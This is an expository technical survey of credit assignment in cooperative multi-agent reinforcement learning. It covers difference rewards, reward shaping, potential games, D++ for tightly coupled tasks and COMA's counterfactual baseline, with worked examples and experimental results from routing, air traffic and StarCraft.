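Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert give a small example in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. Two agents on a row of six squares can each make two moves and collect tokens. Agent 2 is next to a token worth 10, which agent 1 could also reach in two moves. A token worth 5 lies two moves away on agent 2's other side. If agent 2 takes the 10, agent 1 arrives a step later and finds nothing, so the team collects 10. If agent 2 takes the 5 instead, the team collects 15.

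Agent 2 adds 10 to the team's score on the first step by grabbing the 10. But if agent 2 had been absent for the whole episode, agent 1 would have collected that token on the second step. The team's score on the second step is therefore 10 lower than it would have been without agent 2, so agent 2's difference reward for that step is −10. Its difference rewards total 0 over the episode, compared with 5 if it goes the other way. A difference reward that took the first step as given would leave out the −10, and agent 2 would still grab the larger token.

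In a larger version of the task, 10 agents moved around a grid of 100 squares for 10 steps. Agents rewarded for their own tokens did worse than agents that moved at random, because they all chased the most valuable tokens. Agents rewarded with the full shared score learned slowly, while those rewarded with the Wonderful Life utility came close to the best possible result. The full aristocrat utility was impractical to compute, because 4 moves over 10 steps make about a million possible sequences. Tumer and colleagues instead averaged over only the four directions of the latest step, which did no better than the Wonderful Life utility.

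In the token example, agent 1 makes the same moves whether or not agent 2 is there. Teammates that react are harder to handle. Suppose that in the two-site game agent 2 moves second and goes to site A unless agent 1 is already there, in which case it stays home. If agent 1 goes to A, G is 10. If agent 1 goes to B, agent 2 goes to A and G is 16, so B is the better choice.

If we calculate agent 1's difference reward by deleting agent 1 and leaving agent 2 where it ended up, we get 10 − 0 = 10 for A and 16 − 10 = 6 for B, so the reward is higher for the worse action. The proof no longer applies because agent 2's position, and therefore F, depends on what agent 1 did. The correct calculation restarts the game without agent 1. Agent 2 then goes to A in both cases, so F is always 10 and the rewards are 0 for A and 6 for B.

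The correct version requires rerunning the system, which can be impractical or impossible. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, showed how to avoid the rerun when the system is linear, meaning its final state is a sum of separate contributions from each agent's first move. Subtracting agent i's contribution from the observed final state gives the same result as a rerun without that agent. They tested this and related rewards on teams of 50 agents, in linear and some non-linear systems. Some of the rewards were not quite factored but had much less noise, and the teams consistently did better with these than with the exactly factored ones. So a designer who can't get F exactly right may still do well.

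### Routing packets

Internet routing was an early test of the calculation that saves compute by avoiding a rerun. Routers conventionally send each packet along what looks like the quickest path, without regard to the delay this causes other traffic. Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, simulated two small networks, each with a bottleneck, and set G to the total delay of all packets, which the routers were to minimize.

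Wolpert, Tumer and Frank defined an agent as a router paired with a final destination, and gave all agents with the same destination one shared difference reward. Each router calculates how much less delay it would have had without the traffic for that destination. Each packet carries a running total of these differences in its header, and the destination adds up the totals and sends the sum back to the routers. The calculation ignores how routers would have rerouted the other traffic, so the reward isn't guaranteed to be factored. The paper presents the experiment partly as a test of whether that matters.

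The table compares three algorithms by average delay over 50 runs. Two of them had access to the recent load on every router, while the third had to predict its difference reward from past local observations.

| Network and load | Shortest path, full knowledge | Difference reward, full knowledge | Difference reward, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, light | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A, medium | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
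| A, heavy | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| B, light | 2.13 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| B, medium | 4.37 | 3.96 | 4.19 |
| B, heavy | 6.94 | 6.35 | 6.82 |

Shortest-path routing was on average 12.5% slower than routing by the difference reward with full knowledge, which Wolpert, Tumer and Frank give as the theoretical optimum. The learned version closed about 36% of that gap on average, ranging from 46% on network A to 20% on network B, both under heavy load.

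They call the learned result remarkable because the learning routers had only local information. But as a precaution, each router chose at random between its own best guess and the path picked by the shortest-path algorithm with full knowledge of the network, so some of its decisions did use global information. The comparison shows that learning from the difference reward improved on shortest-path routing, but not how well the routers would have done with local information alone.

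### Obtaining the counterfactual

The routing reward took little compute because each router could calculate its own part from a known formula. In other systems, finding out what would have happened without an agent requires a simulation, so a team of n agents needs n additional simulations per episode.

Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, faced this problem with FACET, NASA's simulator of US air traffic. They placed an agent at each of a set of fixes, the points on the map that make up flight plans. Each agent sets how many miles apart the aircraft passing through its fix must stay. A larger distance slows traffic, which relieves congestion further on but causes delays behind the fix. G is a weighted sum of two penalties, one for aircraft that stay too long in a sector of airspace and one that grows exponentially when a sector exceeds its official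 capacity.

The simulator takes seconds to produce the aircraft count for each sector, but calculating the penalties from those counts takes microseconds. Tumer and Agogino therefore looked for a way to estimate the counterfactual counts without more simulations. If only one agent affects each aircraft, the count in a sector is the sum of the agents' separate contributions. If the agents also choose independently, the others' contributions are the same on average whatever agent i does. The average count when agent i picks a given distance, minus the average when it picks the default, is then the agent's own effect. The agent can estimate this effect from past episodes, subtract it from the observed count, and put the result into the penalty formula.

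Agents with personalised rewards reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents that received G, and by up to 67% compared with Monte Carlo estimation, an industry method that simulates various changes and keeps the best one. The typical gain is smaller.

Another approach is to learn a model of G. In *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, Proper and Tumer (2012) trained neural networks on 10,000 randomly generated examples to predict delay and congestion at each airport from the settings of the fixes around it. The sum of these predictions, v, stands in for G, and the difference reward is v(a) − v(a with agent i's distance set to zero). Predictions for airports that agent i doesn't affect cancel out exactly. Agents trained with this reward clearly outperformed those trained with G or a local reward, and the advantage was larger in a test with 400 airports, 14,295 flights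 and 395 agents. The local reward did very badly there because the agents need to coordinate.

Both terms of this reward come from the model, so it is factored with respect to v and serves G only as far as v ranks the agent's actions correctly. Subtracting the model's prediction for the default action from the real G would avoid this risk, because that prediction doesn't depend on what the agent did, even if it is wrong. But errors in the predictions for distant airports would no longer cancel, which would add noise to the agent's reward. Proper and Tumer checked the model by letting agents learn from v in place of G. Performance was about the same, except for a slight loss in the largest test. In *Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal*, Proper and Tumer later reported nearly 200% more reward than with G in a version of the bar problem and 25% lower costs in air traffic.

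The air-traffic model had access to the separate penalties for each airport, but many agents have no such data. Colby, Curran and Tumer's *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Information* lets each agent calculate its difference reward from its own local estimate of G. This led to faster learning and better results in both of the paper's test problems. The method requires no more information than learning from G does, so Bagnell and Ng's bound still applies to it in the worst case.

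*Approximate Difference Rewards for Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Kumar and Lau, 2021) calculates the reward for very large teams of interchangeable agents from aggregate information about the team. It reports better solutions than earlier methods in air traffic control and cooperative navigation. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) combines difference rewards with policy gradients, using the reward function directly if it is known and training a network to predict it otherwise. Predicting the immediate reward is simpler than predicting the whole future return, which COMA's critic has to do.

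### Combining difference rewards with shaping

Difference rewards reduce noise, but they don't guide an agent towards a reward. Reward shaping does this by adding rewards for promising behaviour, but this can go wrong. In one experiment, a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal got a small bonus for every moment it kept its balance, and it learned to ride in circles.

Potential-based shaping avoids such loops. The designer writes a function Φ that scores how promising each state is, and the agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of its normal reward when it moves from state s to s′. Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate terms cancel and the bonuses add up to

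γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If Φ is zero at the end, the total depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change. Shaping of this kind therefore doesn't change a single agent's best policy, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. The shaping adds a constant to the agent's return, much as a difference reward subtracts a term the agent can't influence.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the theory to teams. Shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, but it can change which of them the agents reach. Depending on the potential function Φ, the agents may reach a better or worse equilibrium than they would without shaping.

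It is less clear whether difference rewards always preserve the equilibria. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the 1999 proof also shows that any bonus that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some task. Difference rewards don't have the potential-based form, so they must alter the equilibria of some system. However, Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation*, proved that difference rewards leave the equilibria and the ranking of actions unchanged.

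The two claims are compatible if they concern different situations. When each agent moves once, F can't depend on the agent's action, so it can't change the equilibria. But F can depend on an agent's action if that action affects what its teammates do afterwards, as in the game where agent 2 stays home if A is taken.

Devlin and colleagues combined the two methods in two ways:

- **Counterfactual as Potential (CaP)** gives the agent G plus a shaping bonus in which Φ is the team's score without the agent. This needs no expert knowledge and preserves the equilibria of G. But it adds the teammates' score in the new state and subtracts their score in the old one, so it doesn't remove their noise from the current step as a difference reward does.
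- **Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP)** adds a bonus based on a hand-written Φ to the difference reward. It preserves the equilibria that the agents would have had with difference rewards alone.

They tested both on a beach with five sections and 100 agents. As in the bar problem, a section is most enjoyable with a certain number of visitors, here seven, and the best arrangement crowds most agents into one section. DRiP learned 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. But the Φ used for this result assigned each agent to a section by the agent's number, with seven agents on each of four sections and the rest on the fifth, which nearly gives the agents the solution. CaP beat G but lost to G combined with the same Φ.

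Other versions of Φ gave mixed results. One that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final score, though DRiP with this advice still matched G with the most helpful advice. When the agents had five steps instead of one, the hand-written advice helped agents learning from G much less, and CaP overtook G with that advice.

The other test used four agents and four points of interest on a grid, with G counting only the best observation of each point. Agents rewarded for their own observations did as well as agents with difference rewards on a small grid, and better on a 100-by-100 grid. With few agents and a lot of space, the agents seldom got in one another's way, so a local reward did little harm and was easy to learn from. Points more than ten squares away gave no reward, and the difference reward did not help agents find them. Adding a simple Φ that encouraged agents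 to move away from the centre raised the score with difference rewards by 196%, and this combination beat every other reward in the test.

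## What factored rewards guarantee and what they leave open

When one agent switches actions and its teammates keep theirs, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as G does. A game in which this holds for every agent is called an exact potential game, and G is its potential. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1996, along with the ordinal potential game, in which the two changes only need to have the same sign. If every agent's reward is factored, the team's game is at least an ordinal potential game.

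The best joint action for G is therefore always a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could raise its own reward by changing its action, G would rise too, but G is already at its maximum. The per-site reward in the two-site example lacks this property, because its only equilibrium has both agents at A, which does not maximize G.

Agents that take turns also reach an equilibrium if each switches actions only when this raises its own reward. Every such switch raises G, so a team with finitely many joint actions must eventually run out of such switches. In many other games, this kind of switching can go on forever. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, at least one player can always gain by switching.

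*Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) shows that the equilibria are exactly the points where no agent can raise G by changing its choice alone, though G may still be higher if several agents change together. It also shows that factoredness helps before the team reaches an equilibrium. If every agent's choice already ranks near the top of its alternatives, nearly any change by a single agent lowers G, so the team is close to a local maximum. This matters in practice because, as Tumer and Wolpert note, large adaptive systems seldom operate at or near equilibrium.

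All of this assumes that every agent tries to raise its reward. A programming mistake could make agent 2 in the two-site game prefer whichever site gives it less reward. Agent 2 would then follow agent 1, agent 1 would keep moving away, and the two would never settle, even though both receive G as their reward. Wolpert gives a similar example in which one agent always picks its best action and the other its worst.

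### The climbing game

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied a small game in which learners reliably miss the best outcome. Agent 1 picks a column, agent 2 picks a row, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two equilibria, worth 11 and 7. At the equilibrium worth 7, agent 1 would get −30 by switching to a0 and 6 by switching to a2. Agent 2 would get −30 or 0 by switching. Reaching 11 requires both agents to switch in the same round.

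The learners start by choosing almost at random. Against a random partner, a0 averages about −6.3, a1 about −7.7 and a2 about +3.7, so agent 1 moves to a2. Agent 2 moves to b2 for the same reason, and the team gets 5. Agent 2 then finds that b1 gives 6 as long as agent 1 stays at a2. After that switch, agent 1 finds that a1 gives 7, and both agents stay there. Each switch raises G, as the theory guarantees, but the learners still end up at the lower equilibrium.

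Claus and Boutilier compared agents that learn only the value of their own actions with agents that watch their partner and learn the value of every cell, and the extra information didn't help much. An agent that learns every cell may know that one is worth 11, but it still chooses according to what it expects its partner to do, and it expects b1. If the partner mixes only b0 and b1, a0 is the best choice only when b0 comes up more than about 77% of the time. They prove that both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium if, among other conditions, random exploration fades over time, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Fading exploration also makes it ever less likely that both agents will try something new in the same round, which is the only way to get from 7 to 11.

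A difference reward doesn't change this path. The subtraction removes noise, but the problem here is that a0 is still worse than a2 by 10 on average against a random partner.

Other factored rewards could help, because a designer can transform G in any way that preserves the order of its values. Suppose both agents receive e^G. The reward is then about 60,000 in the cell where G is 11, about 1,100 where G is 7, and practically zero where G is −30. Against a random partner, a0 and b0 now average about 20,000 and no other action averages more than 500, so both agents move toward the best cell. The equilibria are the same as before, but the agents reach a different one. This transformation is dangerous if outcomes are partly random. An action that gives 11 half the time and −30 half the time has an average G of −9.5, but its average e^G is far higher than that of an action that always gives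 7.

Claus and Boutilier varied the size of the penalty in a second game. Two joint actions are worth 10, a safe one is worth 2, and the team receives a negative reward k if each agent plays its part in a different 10-point joint action. With a partner who acts uniformly at random, an action that can lead to 10 averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so the safe action is better on average when k is below −8. In their simulations, the learners reached 10 less often as the penalty grew, and at k = −100 they were almost certain to settle on the joint action worth 2.

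They then tried agents that explore optimistically, judging each action by the best result it could produce if the partner chose the matching action. With k = −10, pure optimism did badly because there are two good outcomes and the agents couldn't agree on one. Weighting the optimism by how likely the partner was to choose the matching action led to an outcome worth 10 every time. These methods require each agent to see what its partner did, and they change how agents explore but not the reward. Value-decomposition methods such as QMIX cannot represent payoff tables with penalties like these.

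### Learning at the same time

The two-site game has no bad equilibrium of the kind in the climbing game. If each agent commits to a single site, the only equilibria are the two in which they split up and score 16. But learning agents usually pick each site with some probability, which adds a third equilibrium.

Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 go to A. The expected team score is

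G(p, q) = 6 + 10p + 10q − 16pq

An agent does better at site B when its partner goes to A with probability above 5/8. If both agents go to A with probability exactly 5/8, neither gains by changing its choice alone, because A and B both give an average reward of 12.25. The reward is 16 when the agents split up and averages 12 when each picks a site at random with equal odds.

Whether the agents get stuck there depends on how they learn. If agent 1 raises its probability by 0.1 and agent 2 lowers its own by 0.1, the expected score rises by 16 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.16, and each change makes the other more worthwhile. If the agents learn separately with a little noise, their probabilities will therefore drift apart until they choose different sites. But designers often train one policy and give every agent a copy. If the agents also can't see anything that tells them apart, p always equals q and the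 best available score is 12.25. Letting the policy take each agent's number as an input removes this limit.

Agents that switch at the same time can also get stuck in a cycle. If both start at A and each always picks the best reply to its partner's last choice, G alternates between 10 and 6, and the average of 8 is worse than choosing at random. Each switch would have raised G if the other agent had not switched too. Random exploration and small learning steps usually break such cycles, and having agents update in turn rules them out.

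### How bad an equilibrium can be

In general, an equilibrium can be arbitrarily far below the best score. If the cell worth 11 in the climbing game were worth 11 million, the cell worth 7 would still be an equilibrium. Some objectives limit this gap. In 2002 Adrian Vetta proved that in what he called valid utility games, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible score.

The result requires G to be zero when no agent acts, never to fall when an agent is added, and to have diminishing returns, meaning that an agent adds no more to a team than it would to part of that team. It also requires each agent's reward to be at least what that agent adds to G, and the rewards to sum to no more than G. Difference rewards with "do nothing" as the default meet the first reward condition by construction and the second because G has diminishing returns.

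The proof for difference rewards takes four steps. Let a be an equilibrium, let o be the best joint action, and let G(a + o) be the score if one team played a and a second team joined it and played o.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| G(o) ≤ G(a + o) | Additional agents never lower G |
| G(a + o) ≤ G(a) + Σ [G(a_-i + o_i) − G(a_-i)] | Each newcomer adds no more than it would to the smaller team without agent i |
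| Each bracket ≤ G(a) − G(a_-i) | At an equilibrium, agent i can't do better by switching to o_i |
| Σ [G(a) − G(a_-i)] ≤ G(a) | Diminishing returns: what the agents add individually can't exceed the total |

Together these give G(o) ≤ 2G(a). Any other factored reward has the same equilibria when agents don't randomise, so the bound also holds for those rewards, including the shared score.

A team can come close to the limit of one half. Suppose agent 1 can reach site X, worth 10, or site Y, worth 9, while agent 2 can reach X or site Z, worth 1. If agent 1 is at X and agent 2 is at Z, the team gets 11. Either agent would lower this to 10 by moving alone, but if both moved, the team would get 19. As Y's value approaches 10 and Z's approaches 0, the ratio of the team's score when neither moves to its score when both move approaches one half.

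The bound also covers some rewards that aren't factored. When the agents at a site share its value equally, each gets at least what it adds to G, and the shares add up to G. With sites worth 10 and 4, the team got 10 out of a possible 14, or about 71%. The per-site rewards add up to more than G, so the bound doesn't apply. With ten agents and ten sites of nearly equal value, these rewards lead every agent to the best site, and the team gets about a tenth of what it could.

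Jason Marden and Adam Wierman studied this problem from the designer's side in their work on distributed welfare games, where agents choose among shared resources and the designer decides how to divide the resulting value. Rewarding each agent with the value it adds always keeps the best joint action stable, but the rewards usually don't sum to G. This hardly matters for software agents, but it does when the rewards are real money. Shapley value rewards, which average the value an agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble, do sum to G and also guarantee that an equilibrium exists. However, they generally take far more computation, and they may make the best joint action unstable, as equal sharing did with sites worth 10 and 4.

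Several tasks from earlier sections fall outside the bound. In the bar problem, one more visitor on a crowded night lowers G. The rover task, which counts only the closest observation of each point, does have diminishing returns, because a second rover at a point can only improve on the first one's observation. A small change to the rover task removes this property.

### Tasks that need several agents at once

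Suppose a point of interest counts only if three rovers observe it together. The first two rovers to arrive add nothing and the third adds the point's full value, the opposite of diminishing returns. If no rover is near the point, no single rover can raise G by going there, so staying away is an equilibrium even if the point is worth more than everything else on the map.

Researchers call such tasks tightly coupled. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) measures the difficulty with a coupling factor, the smallest number of agents that must coordinate before the team receives any reward. Zerbel and Tumer's *The Power of Suggestion* gives the example of a table that takes three agents to lift. An agent that tries to lift it alone is taking the right action but gets no reward, because the others haven't discovered that action yet.

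When too few other agents are in place for one more to matter, the difference reward doesn't help, because the team score G is zero with or without the agent. The reward is still factored, since it and G both rank all the agent's actions as equal, but it carries no information. Suppose 12 rovers each have a 5% chance of being at a given point. If the point requires three observers, one rover's presence decides whether the requirement is met about 8.7% of the time. If it requires six, this falls to about 0.01%, or once in 9,400 attempts.

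Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, proposed a reward for the steps that lead up to a joint success. Where a difference reward removes the agent, D++ compares the real world with one that contains n additional copies of it:

D++(i, n) = [G(with n copies of agent i added) − G] / n

Dividing by n makes the reward larger when fewer partners are missing. Setting n to −1 removes the agent and gives the ordinary difference reward. The algorithm first calculates the difference reward, then calculates D++ with enough copies to satisfy the requirement. If the copies don't give a higher value, the agent receives the difference reward. Otherwise, the algorithm adds copies one at a time until the reward increases, then gives the agent that reward.

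For a point that is worth 10 and requires three rovers, ignoring distance, a rover at the point receives the following:

| Rovers at the point, including this one | Difference reward | D++ | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5, with two copies | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10, with one copy | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D++ alone would stop rewarding the rovers as soon as enough of them had arrived, which is why the algorithm needs both.

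Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots controlled by neural networks. Each robot had its own population of networks. In every round, the algorithm made altered copies of the networks, formed teams at random, and kept the networks that earned the highest rewards. In two tests, 12 identical robots explored 10 points, and each point required three observers in one test and six in the other. In two more tests, nine robots of three types explored 15 points that required either one robot of each type or three of one type and one of each of the others. Robots trained with D++ outperformed those trained with G or difference rewards. Tighter coupling and mixed teams made learning harder with G or difference rewards, but robots trained with D++ could still learn good policies.

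With the extra partners, D++ is no longer factored. A lone rover at the three-rover point receives 5 although it adds nothing to G. If it could have gone to a point worth 3 that needs only one observer, D++ gives it a higher reward for the choice that is worse for the team.

This can help the team. Say three rovers are each at a separate point of this kind, so G is 9, and a shared point worth 10 requires all three. The first rover gets 5 for moving to the shared point, compared with 3 for staying, and G falls to 6. The second gets 10 for joining it, and G falls to 3. When the third arrives, G rises to 10. A factored reward can't lead the rovers to the shared point one at a time, because the first two moves lower G.

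But D++ rewards the first move whether or not the rest of the path is worthwhile. If the shared point is worth 8, the first rover gets 4 for going there, which is more than 3, and the other two follow. The team ends up with 8 instead of 9, and no rover can improve on that alone. If the other two rovers can't get there, the first waits at a point that gives the team no reward.

Zerbel and Tumer address the case where the hypothetical partners are unlikely to arrive. In their example, one agent finds a hexagonal target that requires six observers, and another finds a triangular target that requires three. Plain D++ rewards both agents. Zerbel and Tumer add a supervisor, possibly a person, to choose the hypothetical partners. For the hexagon, it suggests partners that do nothing, so the agent's reward is zero, and for the triangle it suggests useful ones. The supervisor doesn't need to know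 the right policy for each agent, but it must know which joint actions are worth pursuing, and G alone doesn't provide that knowledge.

Copies are also poor substitutes for partners with different abilities. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, trained 10 rovers of mixed types on 18 points that each required three rovers of particular types. Agents that could only imagine copies of themselves failed to coordinate. The original D++ tests gave better results for mixed teams, though the two studies used different learning algorithms and maps. Agents that learned from experience which types of partner tended to produce a reward did over 40% better than agents that picked partner types at random, and the method kept working with up to 15 types.

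Another remedy changes the task during training but keeps the reward factored. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer start with an easy version that requires fewer agents to act together, then raise the requirement in stages. Adding difference rewards to this curriculum improved performance by up to 56% in most cases. The difference reward is factored with respect to each stage's own objective, which in the final stage is the real G. The early stages can still teach habits that don't suit the full task, but in the final stage the agents have a reward that agrees with G to correct those habits.

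## Counterfactual baselines in policy-gradient methods

Computing an agent's difference reward requires knowing what G would have been if the agent had acted differently. This value can come from a formula, extra simulations or a learned model of G. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) wanted to train teams of units in the video game StarCraft, which has no such formula, no obvious default action, and no way to return to an exact earlier moment and replay it with one action changed. Their method, COMA, uses a critic to estimate the value.

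### How COMA works

COMA uses two kinds of neural network, actors and a critic. Each actor is one agent's policy and chooses actions using only that agent's history, h_i. The critic is used only in training. It takes the true state of the game, s, and the actions of all the agents, and estimates Q(s, a_i, a_-i), the expected return if the team takes those actions now and follows its current policies afterwards.

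Training repeats four steps:

1. The team plays episodes with its current policies, and every agent receives the same team reward.
2. The algorithm moves the critic's estimates toward targets that mix the rewards that followed with the critic's own estimates for later steps.
3. The algorithm calculates an advantage for each agent at each step.
4. Each actor makes its chosen action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

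The advantage is

A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_-i) − Σ π_i(a′ | h_i) Q(s, a′, a_-i)

The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, averages Q over agent i's own actions while the state and the teammates' actions stay fixed. Replacing Q with G gives the aristocrat utility. Using Q accounts for delayed effects. In the token example, agent 2 can grab a token that its teammate was about to collect. An accurate critic gives that move a low value because the teammate will arrive to find nothing.

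COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of a single agent. One pass through the network therefore gives every Q in the formula, which makes the sum quick to compute, and a batch of five passes covers a team of five. If each agent has ten actions, the critic needs ten outputs, whereas a network with one output for every joint action would need 100,000. However, the agent takes only one action at a time, so each observed return directly trains one output, and the other nine depend on what the network has learned from similar situations.

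### Why the expected update doesn't change

Write b(s, a_-i) for the baseline. On average over agent i's own choice of action, it adds this to the agent's update, apart from a minus sign:

Σ π_i(a′ | h_i) ∇ log π_i(a′ | h_i) b(s, a_-i)

The gradient of log π_i is ∇π_i / π_i, so the π_i in front cancels and leaves Σ ∇π_i(a′ | h_i) b(s, a_-i). The baseline is the same for every a′, so it can move outside the sum, leaving b times the gradient of Σ π_i(a′ | h_i). That gradient is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The argument works for any baseline that doesn't depend on agent i's action, even an inaccurate one.

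With the baseline gone, summing the remaining terms ∇ log π_i × Q over the agents gives ∇ log π × Q, where π is the joint policy. This is the ordinary policy gradient for a single learner that controls the whole team and receives the team reward. Foerster and colleagues can therefore use an existing proof that such a learner reaches a local optimum, provided, among other conditions, that the critic learns much faster than the actors and has a suitable form. The optimum is only local, so COMA can still miss the best joint action. In the climbing game, its expected update moves the agents away from the cell worth 11, just as the shared reward does.

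The proof also removes the self-consistency problem that led Wolpert and Tumer to prefer a fixed default action. A policy gradient keeps no old estimates that a shifting average could make misleading. Suppose again that agent 1 in the two-site game goes to A with probability 0.9 and its partner is at A. The subtracted average is 10.6, so the advantage is −0.6 for A and +5.4 for B. If the policy has one parameter that makes A more likely, ∇ log π is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, and the average update is

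0.9 × 0.1 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × (−0.9) × 5.4 = −0.54

Using the raw scores of 10 and 16 instead of the advantages also gives −0.54. By the next update, the probabilities and the baseline have changed, but the baseline's average contribution is still zero.

### Errors in the critic

The critic can make the agents' rewards disagree with G, although the baseline can't. COMA's policy update doesn't use the actual return, because both terms of the advantage come from the critic. The advantage is therefore factored with respect to the critic's estimates but not necessarily with respect to G, as with Proper and Tumer's learned model of G.

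Suppose the critic in the example above values B at 9 instead of 16 when the partner is at A. The average update is then +0.09 instead of −0.54, and agent 1 learns to go to A even more often. The error can persist because the critic gets new evidence about B only when the agent goes there, which happens one time in ten and becomes rarer. According to *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space (2026)*, the baseline is accurate only if the critic's values for the actions an agent didn't take have been trained enough.

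If the critic overrates a situation by the same amount whatever agent i does, the error cancels in the subtraction. As with the learned model of G, the designer could use the real return as the first term and the critic only for the baseline, which would remove the bias but bring back noise.

One error in COMA arises because its critic evaluates actions from the true state, while its actors choose them from their histories. Amato, following work by Lyu and colleagues, calls critics of this kind unsound under partial observability. In his example, two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. They can open a door or listen for the tiger, and listening gives an unreliable clue. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left ten times in a row is much better off than one that has heard nothing. But a critic that receives only the state has one value for "tiger on the left" and one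 for "tiger on the right", so it rates both agents' situations the same. Listening therefore seems to have no benefit, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first.

The bias comes from Q, which averages over all the histories that lead to a state. The baseline again adds none, because its average contribution to the gradient is zero whether or not the critic uses the state. Foerster and colleagues' convergence proof does not account for the bias in Q because it treats the team's policy as a function of the state. Giving the critic both the history and the state removes the bias, because averaging its values over the possible states gives the correct value for the history. Amato reports that critics of this kind often perform best. State-only critics can still do well in games where the agents see nearly everything.

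### The StarCraft experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles against the game's built-in AI, with one agent for each unit. They limited each agent's view to its firing range, which cut the win rate of a hand-written rule, "run forward and attack one enemy at a time", from 98% to 66% in five-marine battles. Every agent received the same reward, which was the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus 10 for each kill. A win added 200 plus the team's remaining health.

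The table gives the mean percentage of battles won at the end of training, over 35 training runs of each method on each map, with 95% confidence intervals. Each independent learner's critic received only its own agent's history. The third column shows a variant that has a central critic and subtracts an ordinary baseline, the estimated value of the state, from Q.

| Map | Better of two independent learners | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
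|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 ± 6 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 |
| 5 marines | 63 ± 2 | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 ± 5 | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 ± 9 | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 |

COMA beat the ordinary baseline on all four maps, by 4 to 10 points. The two methods' intervals overlap on three of the maps, so each of those results is weak evidence alone, though four results in the same direction are more convincing. The largest gap was on the map with five marines, which was also used to tune the settings. On three maps, the central critic accounted for more of the gain over independent learning than the counterfactual baseline did.

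Training was also more stable with COMA than with a critic that estimates only the state's value. As an agent settles on one action, the average value over its actions approaches that action's value, so the advantage shrinks toward zero and the updates get smaller.

The best COMA team won 95% of the five-marine battles, while the best published controller, which saw the whole map and commanded every unit, won 100%. With dragoons and zealots, the best COMA team won 65% and the best such controller won 90%. Foerster and colleagues also tried more elaborate critics for larger teams and concluded that the main limit was the difficulty of exploring together, not the central critic.

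### How much noise the baseline removes

The example of 50 independent pairs shows the baseline's purpose. Suppose every agent picks its site with equal odds and each policy has one parameter, as above. Each agent's update is then plus or minus half the signal it receives. The table gives the variance of one update for three signals, assuming the critic is exact.

| Signal | One pair | 50 pairs |
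|---|---|---|
| G minus its overall average | 4.25 | 224.75 |
| COMA's advantage | 4 | 4 |
| Average G for the agent's own action, minus the overall average | 0 | 0 |

The average update is 0.5 in every case, and only the first signal's variance grows with the team.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general version of this. They compared each estimator with a decentralised one, which corresponds to the last row of the table, and bounded the additional variance:

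- central critic without a baseline: at most (n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)
- COMA: at most (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

Here n is the number of agents, ε is the largest advantage that any agent's action can have, B is an upper bound on the size of ∇ log π, and γ is the discount factor. COMA's baseline removes the factor n − 1.

The bounds assume exact critics, which makes all three estimators look better than they would with learned critics. The last row has no noise because it assumes the average of G is already known for each of the agent's actions, and estimating that average from noisy scores was the original problem. COMA's critic also has to learn from the shared score, so Bagnell and Ng's lower bound applies to it whenever the state and the joint action give no further information about which agents did well. The baseline reduces the noise in the actors' updates, but not the amount of experience the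 critic needs in the worst case.

Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate, and it differs from COMA's. It also averages Q over the agent's own actions, but it weights each action by its probability times the squared length of ∇ log π. Actions that the agent seldom takes have longer gradients, so they count for more than in COMA's average. In the example where agent 1 goes to A 90% of the time and its partner is at A, COMA's baseline is 10.6 and the optimal one is 15.4. With the optimal baseline, the update is −0.54 whichever site the agent picks. With COMA's, it is −0.06 after going to A and −4.86 after going to B.

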